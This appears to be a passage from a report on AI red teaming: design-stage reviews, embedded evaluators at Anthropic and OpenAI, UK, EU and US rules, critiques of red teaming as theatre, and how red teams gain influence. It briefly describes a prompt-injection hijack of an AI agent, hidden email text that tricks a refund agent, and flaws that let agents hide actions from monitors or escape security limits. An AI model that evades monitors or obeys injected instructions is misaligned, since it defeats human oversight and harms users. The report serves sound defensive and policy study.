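At each company, someone other than the testers has the power to stop a release. One reason is that someone has to weigh a flaw against the value of the product. Another is that testers who could block a launch might come under even more pressure to find nothing. But a red team's influence then depends on how much of its report reaches the people who decide, and on whether those people have to explain overruling the team.

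### Reviews that come before training

For a company that trains models, the design stage includes choosing the data, architecture and training method. OpenAI's review of a model before staff use it comes after most of these choices, but it may come before anyone decides what a product built on the model can do.

Developers have sometimes given outside testers unfinished models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had sent outside organisations early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model, as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Testing a checkpoint leaves time to change the later training, but the architecture and much of the data are already fixed.

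Early access to a system does not always lead to early red teaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The team used this access to understand the architecture, and red-teamed the product after its release. It found two ordinary security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of protections in the product's design. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, the team could take control of the computer session about half the time. It is unclear whether the team could have found this combination from the architecture alone.

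*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that developers should do risk-management work before the final training run because this reduces the burden later. Companies moved closer to this view in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and building in safeguards earlier during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. The proposal covers continuing a run, so the model would already exist.

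Anthropic has acted at an earlier stage of development. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest part of training, by at least six weeks to meet a higher standard of safety and security. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Before it uses major changes to its algorithms in training, it is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting model.

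Of these measures, the assessment of algorithms is the closest to a design-stage review, because Anthropic can still reject the algorithm. Whether the assessment provides security input depends on who does it. It is useful for a researcher to check that a new method keeps the model's reasoning readable, but someone trained to attack models might ask how a model could learn to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

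### Outside assessors inside the companies

Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most testing still takes place within the companies. When outsiders took part, they mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before deployment, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI recommends that developers instead give independent evaluators access to internal systems, documents and staff. It wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious problems.

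In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, office space, company computers and access much like that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can therefore examine much of what Anthropic does, but not the choice of architecture, which is one of the main decisions in a model's design.

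Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose of independent evaluators is to provide public accountability for decisions when the company cannot publish all the evidence. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how tests go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, and critics think this limits their independence.

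OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on details that the blogger thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor and host | What the assessor examines | Particular terms on publication |
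|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
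| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models, including during training | Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |

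Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule would affect any attempt to find out who was consulted about a design. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a security colleague objected to a change in training and that a manager went ahead anyway. Without a written record of the objection, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

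OpenAI's agreements drew immediate criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

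Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A company can reasonably have some control over who enters its building, since an assessor could take trade secrets to a competitor, but it is harder to defend controlling which employees an assessor can interview, because employees may know which objections the company ignored.

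Embedded assessors could notice problems early enough for a developer to change its next model, and Goodfire will work on training runs while they are in progress. But none of these arrangements gives outsiders a formal say in what a company builds. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions. Outsiders should learn more from it about who influences a launch, but probably little about the original design.

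### British and European rules

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles. The second is to design an AI system for security as well as functionality and performance. The code uses "shall" for requirements that anyone claiming to follow it must meet, and "should" for recommendations.

A company building the email assistant under this code would have to assess the security risks when deciding whether to create it. The company would have to design the assistant to withstand adversarial attacks and give it only the permissions on other systems it needs for its function. A summariser does not need to send mail, so the company would have to drop that permission or explain what it was for.

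The code is much less definite about who does this work. It requires staff to be trained in AI security, and if a company has someone responsible for the data, that person must take part in discussions about the system's requirements. A later principle, on testing, recommends independent security testers with relevant skills but does not require them. A team could therefore meet the design principle with an assessment that its own developers wrote after some training, without consulting a specialist in attacks. Those developers might misjudge where an attacker has to be, as developers in the interviews did.

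ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles and arranges them by stage of a system's life, from secure design to disposal. It is also voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract. The shop with the refund agent could ask its supplier for the risk assessment that the standard requires and check whether the assessment mentions customers' emails.

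The EU AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The systems must resist attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples. Providers can test at any point during development but must test before the system is sold or put into use. The Act lets providers choose whom to consult.

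The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The email assistant and the refund agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

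Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, adds that qualified independent evaluators should usually test the model too. Developers can do without these evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, so these duties cover training but few of the decisions made before it.

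### State law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing it. The law doesn't require them to consult outside evaluators, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

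These laws concern disasters. OpenAI's framework for California covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A refund agent that pays false claims is very unlikely to cause losses that large.

| Rule | Duty at the design stage | Duty by the time of release | Must a company consult attack specialists at design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard (voluntary) | Assess security risks before deciding to build; limit permissions | Test security, preferably with independent testers | No |
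| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risks through design; build in resistance to attacks | Test the system | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable models | Little before pre-training | Adversarial testing; under the code, usually with outside evaluators | No |
| California's act | None specific | Publish risk assessments and the part outsiders played | No |

One argument for letting companies choose whom to consult is that a law requiring every team to consult a certified red teamer would create a queue for the few who are available, and companies would soon find someone to sign the form cheaply. A duty to limit permissions applies whoever does the work, and an inspector can check whether they have been limited. But a team that has never heard of prompt injection will not know which permissions are dangerous, so the duty works best where someone already has that knowledge.

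Governments seem to be in no hurry to require consultation. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but adds that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory assessments before training or internal deployment, with regulators able to block either. Such a law would involve the state in decisions that companies now make alone.

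### The charge that red teaming is theatre

Companies write many of these documents partly to reassure the public, so it is unclear whether the testing changes anything. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that red teaming can become "security theater", a criticism they take from the survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues.

Even a simple program can take more routes than anyone can test. A sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices produces about a million routes, and 40 choices produce about a trillion. A language model accepts almost any text, so testers can try only a tiny sample of possible inputs. Suppose 3,000 attacks on a refund agent all fail. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, and even that limit assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones.

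Companies and governments nevertheless want to call models safe. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies use routines and announcements to fill the gap between what tests can establish and what the public wants to hear. For example, a company acknowledges a danger, points to its red team and promises more research. Spelda and Stritecky call this process "securitisation", a term they borrow from the study of security policy. In their account, an organisation gains the standing to say what is safe by visibly and routinely managing a risk.

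Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies' own red-teaming practices can influence the rules. The revoked US executive order of 2023 relied on red teaming to find harmful capabilities, and they suggest that companies' practices had helped make red teaming acceptable as a sufficient test. The company chooses the threat, the testers and how much to publish, so it can design a test that it will pass, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

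The argument about testing is sound, but it does not show that red teaming is theatre. Testing cannot guarantee that a bridge or an ordinary program is safe either, and engineers still find faults that way. Testing is theatre if the company would have done the same thing whatever the testers found. Spelda and Stritecky mainly analyse public statements and earlier research, so they cannot establish whether that is true of any particular company. Decisions that set a developer back, such as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, are harder to explain as theatre, although the public mostly has only the companies' word for the reasons.

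As a remedy, they recommend small models trained for a single field, such as one that LinkedIn built to match candidates with jobs. Testers can cover a short list of tasks more thoroughly, and it is easier to work out who should take part. But this is a design decision, so someone would have to suggest it before the company chose its model, and red teams usually start after that.

Supporters of public commitments can argue that even a promise made for show gives outsiders something to check. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a third-level model, Claude Opus 4, without the detailed warning signs that the promise had included. Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the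 old approach and that its current policy did define thresholds for the fourth level. Whoever was right, the dispute was possible only because Anthropic had published its commitments, though it also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary promise before it has to keep it.

California's law strengthens this reply by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and allowing fines for materially false statements about whether they do. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but perhaps also to make vaguer ones, using "may solicit" instead of "will consult".

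### Evidence that companies comply

All these documents show what companies have promised or what the law requires. There is much less evidence of what companies actually do, and some of the most systematic work compares documents with one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company with an excellent framework would score well even if its staff did not follow it.

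METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to describing what developers do. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Much of the information about internal practice came from the developers themselves.

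In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and another that might let OpenAI's coding agent escape its security limits. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose the cuts. Apollo's later agreement is better on this point because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

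The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with real access find problems a company has missed, but it did not examine whether OpenAI had consulted an attack specialist when it designed the monitoring system. The four newer assessments may leave a similar gap because, as thezvi points out, none of them is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Court cases may eventually produce better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over emails and meeting notes that embedded assessors have no right to publish.

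None of these sources tested whether companies follow the design principles in the UK code or the ETSI standard. An auditor could test this by asking for the risk assessment made when the company decided to build the system, then checking its date, who wrote it and which permissions changed because of it.

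## How red teams gain influence inside organisations

Few rules oblige a company to consult attack specialists while it designs a system, and red teams rarely have the power to stop a release, so they mostly have to get other people to act. They can do this through a senior sponsor, a place in design meetings, release criteria, tools that engineers run themselves, arguments about business risk, or outside pressure. Much of the evidence on these routes comes from related work by New York City's cyber defenders, military red teams and people who raise ethical concerns at technology companies.

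### Threat modelling at New York City's cyber command

*The Battle for New York* reports a 2017 study in which Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Of its 67 employees, 25 completed the study. Most were technicians, such as security engineers and network administrators. The participants had nearly 15 years' experience on average, but none had applied a threat-modelling method at work.

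Each participant attended a one-hour class, where they practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and on an invented online shop. In a second hour, they applied the method to their own job while a researcher asked questions. The method, called Center of Gravity, comes from military strategy and has five main steps:

1. State what the organisation is trying to achieve and list the assets it uses to do so.
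2. Choose the asset on which all the others depend, which is the centre of gravity.
3. Work out what this asset does and what it needs in order to work.
4. For each need, ask what would make it fail and who or what could cause that.
5. Write a plan to prevent the failure.

For the shop with the refund agent, the centre of gravity might be the payment system. That system depends on refund requests being genuine, and a stranger could introduce false ones by email.

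Participants took about 37 minutes on average to produce a plan, and together they proposed 147 protective measures. They said a third of these were new, almost a third improved on existing measures, and the rest were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged 24 of the 25 plans at least somewhat likely to deal with the threats. They thought 16 were detailed enough for staff to start immediately.

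Within a week, six participants had used a wall of the main meeting room to list urgent priorities, which staff worked through in two-week rounds. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants said they had carried out at least one of their measures, and 20 said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily work. Four of the five who did not said they were too busy with urgent tasks.

After 120 days, new controls in eight areas were still in place, and Stevens and colleagues had data on three of them. Staff had installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored computers, and the sensors detected 541 attempted intrusions. An extra login step, introduced for 80 accounts, had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones. The city had also invited outside researchers to attack one of its web services for a day, and the seventeen who took part found three unknown flaws. The city then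 made the programme permanent.

These security results are less impressive than they look, because there was no control group and the participants were volunteers. New sensors on unmonitored computers would probably have detected intrusions no matter how staff chose the computers. The study is better evidence about how to gain influence. Many of the measures, such as the extra login step, were familiar, but the organisation had not adopted them even though it complied with the relevant security standards. Two hours of training per person led it to adopt them. The training probably had this effect because many of the people who found the problems also worked on the affected systems, and because leaders followed progress on the board. A red team that sends its report to another department lacks both advantages.

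The 120-day check covered the new controls, so it cannot show whether staff were still doing threat modelling. The systems were already running, so the study also did not test threat modelling at the design stage.

### Senior sponsors and design meetings

A red team has more influence when a senior sponsor supports it, because a product manager can ignore a tester's report more easily than a question about it from their own boss. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) calls this support "top cover". The sponsor protects the red team's independence and makes sure the organisation considers its findings seriously, but does not have to accept them.

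The board, which advises the US defence secretary, cites a Navy programme set up in the early 1970s to find ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The programme had stable funding and access to the submarines' technical details. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections, and was still running three decades later. At the shop, a tester could similarly report to the head of finance rather than to the manager who promised customers instant refunds.

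For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Ethics workers therefore relied on personal relationships. One tried to find out who had the most influence in each product team, so that this person would be in the room when he presented his results.

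Relationships like these are easily lost. Companies in the study frequently reorganised their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. In New York, four participants called their organisation's reliance on personal relationships a critical weakness, and two recommended formalising these arrangements through agreements or law. A sponsor can also compromise a red team's independence, because its members may start trying to work out what the sponsor wants to hear.

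Even strong support at the top may not spread red teaming through a large organisation. In 2003, the board drafted a memo for the defence secretary to send to the whole department. *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009) reports that five years later the board was still asking the Pentagon to use red teams at every level, from policy to operations. The practice may have grown in between, but evidently not as much as the board wanted.

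Red teamers who attend design meetings can object to a design before anyone builds it. Ali and colleagues' participants had good experiences when product teams consulted them while still developing an idea. More often, teams came to them after training the model, and everyone then rushed to make changes before launch. One ethics worker thought very early contact would prevent most of the anger that late suggestions caused.

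However, the people who most need advice may not ask for it. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director whose work depended heavily on automation. He bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team, and said that each team had its own standards and that launches were reviewed anyway. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He would probably never have sought advice voluntarily, which is a reason to make consultation a fixed step in every project.

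People may also attend a meeting and say nothing. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied three corporate teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all. Each group played a card game about what could go wrong with AI products, and 15 of the participants then gave interviews about how they raised concerns at work. One woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken instead. Another had been told she was too negative, so she had started disagreeing only about the subjects she cared about most.

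Several participants were more careful when managers were present, but the one team that played with its manager said it could speak freely. Sixteen participants are too few to show how common either experience is. Still, a junior red teamer in a design review will probably feel similar pressure. The chair could reduce it by asking for written objections beforehand, or by letting the red teamer speak before the senior engineer.

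The Defense Science Board describes a case in which silence had much worse consequences. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their plan in a war game. Someone asked what the Japanese carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank. The answer was vague, and nobody prepared a better one. The admiral running the game overruled the umpires when they ruled against his own side. Many officers were dissatisfied with the plan but did not say so, and American carriers did appear during the battle.

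### Release criteria and tools for engineers

A red team that persuades a manager to fix a flaw may have to persuade them again if the flaw returns in the next version. It can avoid this by turning the finding into a release criterion. Suppose testers discover that hidden text in an email makes a shop's AI refund agent pay out more than the customer spent. They could collect 500 such emails, and the shop could agree not to release any version that overpays in response to any of them.

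Criteria fit the way many technology companies already work. Ali and colleagues found that product teams focused on numerical targets because promotions depended on them. One ethics worker was told that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make ethics part of a headline target. But when ethics workers recommended toolkits for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. A red team testing the refund agent has an easier job, because everyone can agree that the agent should make no false payments.

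Criteria that list approved concerns make those concerns legitimate, but they also implicitly exclude others, which become harder for people to raise. Widder and colleagues discuss this as "discursive closure", a term from earlier research on organisations. One participant said that her company's internal ethics tools focused on narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, more than on the system's wider effects on society.

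Checklists can also protect workers who raise concerns. Widder and colleagues cite a study in which some workers feared being labelled troublemakers for raising fairness problems. A checklist could help them because they would only be asking a question the company had already approved. Ending a release checklist with the question "What could an attacker do that the other items do not cover?" could keep this benefit while restricting discussion less.

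Red teams can also give engineers tools for attacking their own work. An engineer who finds a flaw this way can fix it before anyone else knows about it, which avoids embarrassment and leaves the red team more time for harder problems. Some of Ali and colleagues' participants focused on making automated ethics tools as easy to use as possible so that product teams would be more likely to adopt them.

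Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools might help red teamers present their findings as legitimate, but they did not test this. It would also depend on the quality of the tools. Of their 15 main interviewees, 11 had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the tools available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not fit their needs. One researcher said that experts in each field would first have to supply examples for a tool to learn from.

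An engineer who gets a clean result from a tool may also see no reason to talk to the red team. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) argues for building infrastructures instead of tools, because this approach considers the broader processes around a product. At the shop, that might mean supplementing the attack script with a repair budget and a record of objections, since the script alone doesn't give engineers time to fix the flaws they find.

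### Business risk and outside pressure

One of Ali and colleagues' participants rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, which everyone could support. Red teamers can likewise describe their findings in terms that matter to product teams. "The agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" may mean little to a product manager, but a manager who hears "A stranger can get $100 from us with one email, and nothing stops them from sending a thousand" can see that $100,000 is at risk.

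This is an example of soft resistance, which means trying to change a company from within through small steps it will tolerate. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work*, Wong studied people at large US technology companies who research and design how customers use products. They tried to make room for their expertise, make social values visible to colleagues, and change how their companies dealt with those values. Wong calls these tactics "soft" because they often relied on the industry's usual language and ways of thinking.

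Ren and colleagues think red teamers would find it difficult to gain influence, because they have little contact with users and so can't support their arguments with user research. This is probably true of testers who check a chatbot for banned words, but a tester who has obtained a false refund from a shop's chatbot needs user research less, because the shop can see how much the attack cost.

Arguments about business risk fail when the harm costs the company nothing. The intern who had three bosses worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team looked for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw no strong enough evidence while he was there, so the company's priorities did not change. A tester who found that the refund agent leaked customers' addresses could have the same difficulty. Someone who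 always argues from cost may also struggle to argue later that the company should fix a flaw even at a loss.

Two other studies suggest that staff may not be able to do enough from within. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that AI ethics professionals sometimes had enough power to change products, but it warns against relying on them without robust regulation. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) recommends that designers combine their small acts of resistance into a strategy, but notes that larger changes may have to come from above.

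Outside pressure makes a problem more expensive to ignore. A customer can refuse to sign a contract, a regulator can impose a penalty, and bad publicity can reduce sales. The Defense Science Board describes a commission that the US Congress created to assess the threat from ballistic missiles. In 1998, the commission examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The board thought the commission had perhaps influenced the missile defence programme's managers more than any other outside red team, partly because it made them readier to accept later red-team work. However, Donald Rumsfeld had chaired the commission and by 2003 was the defence secretary the board was advising, so the board's praise deserves some caution, and a red team's influence does not show that its conclusions were right.

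Internal red teams take a risk when they seek outside help. The board lists leaking among the common reasons red teams fail, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that shares its findings with outsiders. University researchers in Ren and colleagues' study reported problems directly to regulators, but company testers largely avoided this. A tester who goes to a regulator may get one dangerous flaw fixed but never be shown another design. Going to a regulator may be worth it if the flaw could seriously hurt people, but it is a poor way to handle ordinary disagreements.

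Customers can put pressure on a supplier's managers, which is less risky for the supplier's red team than leaking information. If a shop asks how the supplier's refund agent handles instructions hidden in emails, the red team can take that question to the managers. The shop should ask before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

### Where security staff differ from ethics staff

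Ethics workers and red teamers both bring unwelcome news to people with more authority. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one to discover a serious problem close to a launch, and thought he would have no protection if he had to report it. Many participants said that colleagues from marginalised groups were more exposed to such pressure.

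Security staff have an important advantage over ethics workers because they can often prove their point, for example by showing that an agent paid a false refund. Ethics workers often had to begin by explaining what fairness meant, while both the law and the research were unclear. Many companies also have deadlines for fixing security flaws, so a security engineer can cite an existing rule where an ethics worker has to ask for a favour. One of Widder and colleagues' participants noticed that a large enough ethical problem became a product question instead. A working attack can probably turn a security problem into a product question faster.

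In a design meeting, however, a red teamer has no system to attack and can only argue about what might happen, so their position is much closer to an ethics worker's. Engineers told one participant in Widder and colleagues' study that her concern was an edge case that would never happen, and a product manager could easily say the same about an attack hidden in white text in a customer's email. A red teamer could respond with a recording of the same attack on a similar product.

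The comparison also holds better for some red teamers than for others. Someone who tests a chatbot for harmful advice has to persuade colleagues that the advice is harmful, much as an ethics worker would. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may be missing the companies with the strictest rules.

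### Closeness and independence

Most of these routes bring red teamers closer to the people whose work they attack. That helps them get flaws fixed, but Ren and colleagues' interviews suggest it can also make them less inventive. The Defense Science Board saw some red teams fail when they lost their independence to the bureaucracy around them, and others when they were so far from the decisions that managers treated them as sideline critics. The table compares five of the military efforts the Board examined.

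| Red team | Contact with the builders | What the board reported |
|---|---|---|
| Navy submarine security | Had the technical details but answered to an official outside the programme | Effective over three decades |
| Air Force | Worked with the builders but independent of project offices | Measured success by changes to plans, such as a smaller first production run |
| Missile defence, probing the system's own weaknesses | Needed constant, detailed exchange | Hard to achieve and sustain |
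| Missile defence, imagining an enemy's countermeasures | Very little | Little effect on the programme |
| Missile defence, junior staff building countermeasures | Received no classified information | Some devices worked in flight tests, but the effect was unclear |

The junior staff's work shows that a distant team can find real weaknesses. Each mission used about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees and no special knowledge of missile defence. They designed countermeasures with commercial software and electronics, and often built them with standard machine tools. After more than a dozen missions, the board still could not tell whether the teams' work had made much difference to the programme. The table is only weak evidence that distance was the reason, because the board relied on its members' experience and on information from the programmes.

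Closeness does not help if the organisers have already decided the result. Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, was supposed to be an experiment that gave the opposing force some freedom of action. The board concluded that it was more of a demonstration, because the way the organisers arranged events left no room for free play. The opposing force's commander complained about this afterwards.

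Timing involves a similar compromise. Staff at the US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, told the board they needed red teams earlier, before large sums of money, and therefore egos and careers, depended on an idea. The board agreed that red teams often arrive too late, but warned that a heavy-handed one can kill a promising idea too early. An adviser at the first meeting about the refund agent should therefore spend more time on its permissions than on whether the idea is good.

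A red team's effect depends on how many flaws it finds and how many of those the builders fix. In a hypothetical example, an adviser who works closely with the builders finds five serious flaws in a system, and the builders fix four. A team that has little contact with them tests the same system once it is finished and finds eight, but the builders fix only two, half as many as they fixed for the adviser.

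If the company uses both early advice and late testing, the late testers start with the six flaws that remain. At the same rates, they find about five and the builders fix about one, so the total number fixed rises from four to just over five. The benefit would be larger if early advice made the builders more willing to accept late findings, and smaller if neither the advisers nor the testers thought to look for the remaining flaws.

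### Rotation, separate roles and outside participants

An organisation can rotate people through its red team. The Defense Science Board expected most members to serve temporarily, and reported that they often called the experience the best training they had ever had. An engineer might spend six months attacking other teams' products and then return to their own team with a better idea of how attackers think. Rotation would also bring in new people who had not yet fallen into the red team's habits.

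Rotating staff through a red team is harder when the work takes years to learn, as adversarial machine learning does, so the team also needs some permanent specialists. The board also saw that engineers find it hard to challenge a chief engineer they have worked for and will work for again. The company should therefore avoid assigning people to attack their own department's products.

A security champion is an engineer who speaks for security within their own team. Champions attend every meeting and know the product well, so they can object on the day someone proposes a dangerous permission. But the manager they have to contradict may also decide whether they get promoted. Champions would be safer if they could take a disagreement to someone outside the team, such as the red team's sponsor.

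If different people advise on the design and run the final test, the test stays independent, but this costs more and the testers need time to learn the system. The company could give the testers the design documents at the start but hold back the adviser's list of likely attacks until they have tried their own ideas. The US Missile Defense Agency used a third group, called a white team, to encourage its attackers and builders to exchange information. A small organisation could give that job to one person, who would also record which findings the builders rejected and why.

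Outside participants have no obligations to the product manager and may notice things that staff overlook. One Missile Defense Agency red team consisted entirely of British citizens. They had no contact with the American system's builders and tried to learn as much as they could about it from unclassified US sources and foreign ones. At the public events that Singh and colleagues observed, ordinary people tried to make AI systems misbehave and learned how such systems fail. That knowledge may be useful even if the developer changes nothing.

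Singh and colleagues point out that the public can usually only evaluate systems that developers have already built. They want developers to draw on people's everyday experience of harm earlier, while the system can still be changed. Outsiders' advice is also easy to ignore. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out. That figure may sound worse than it is, because a single rejected recommendation is enough for an auditor to be counted.

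Before it builds anything, the shop could describe the planned refund agent to a few customers and a fraud investigator from another company, and ask how they would cheat it. These outsiders would need no access to the code and would see no trade secrets beyond the plan. Someone at the shop who can still change the agent's permissions should be there to hear the answers.
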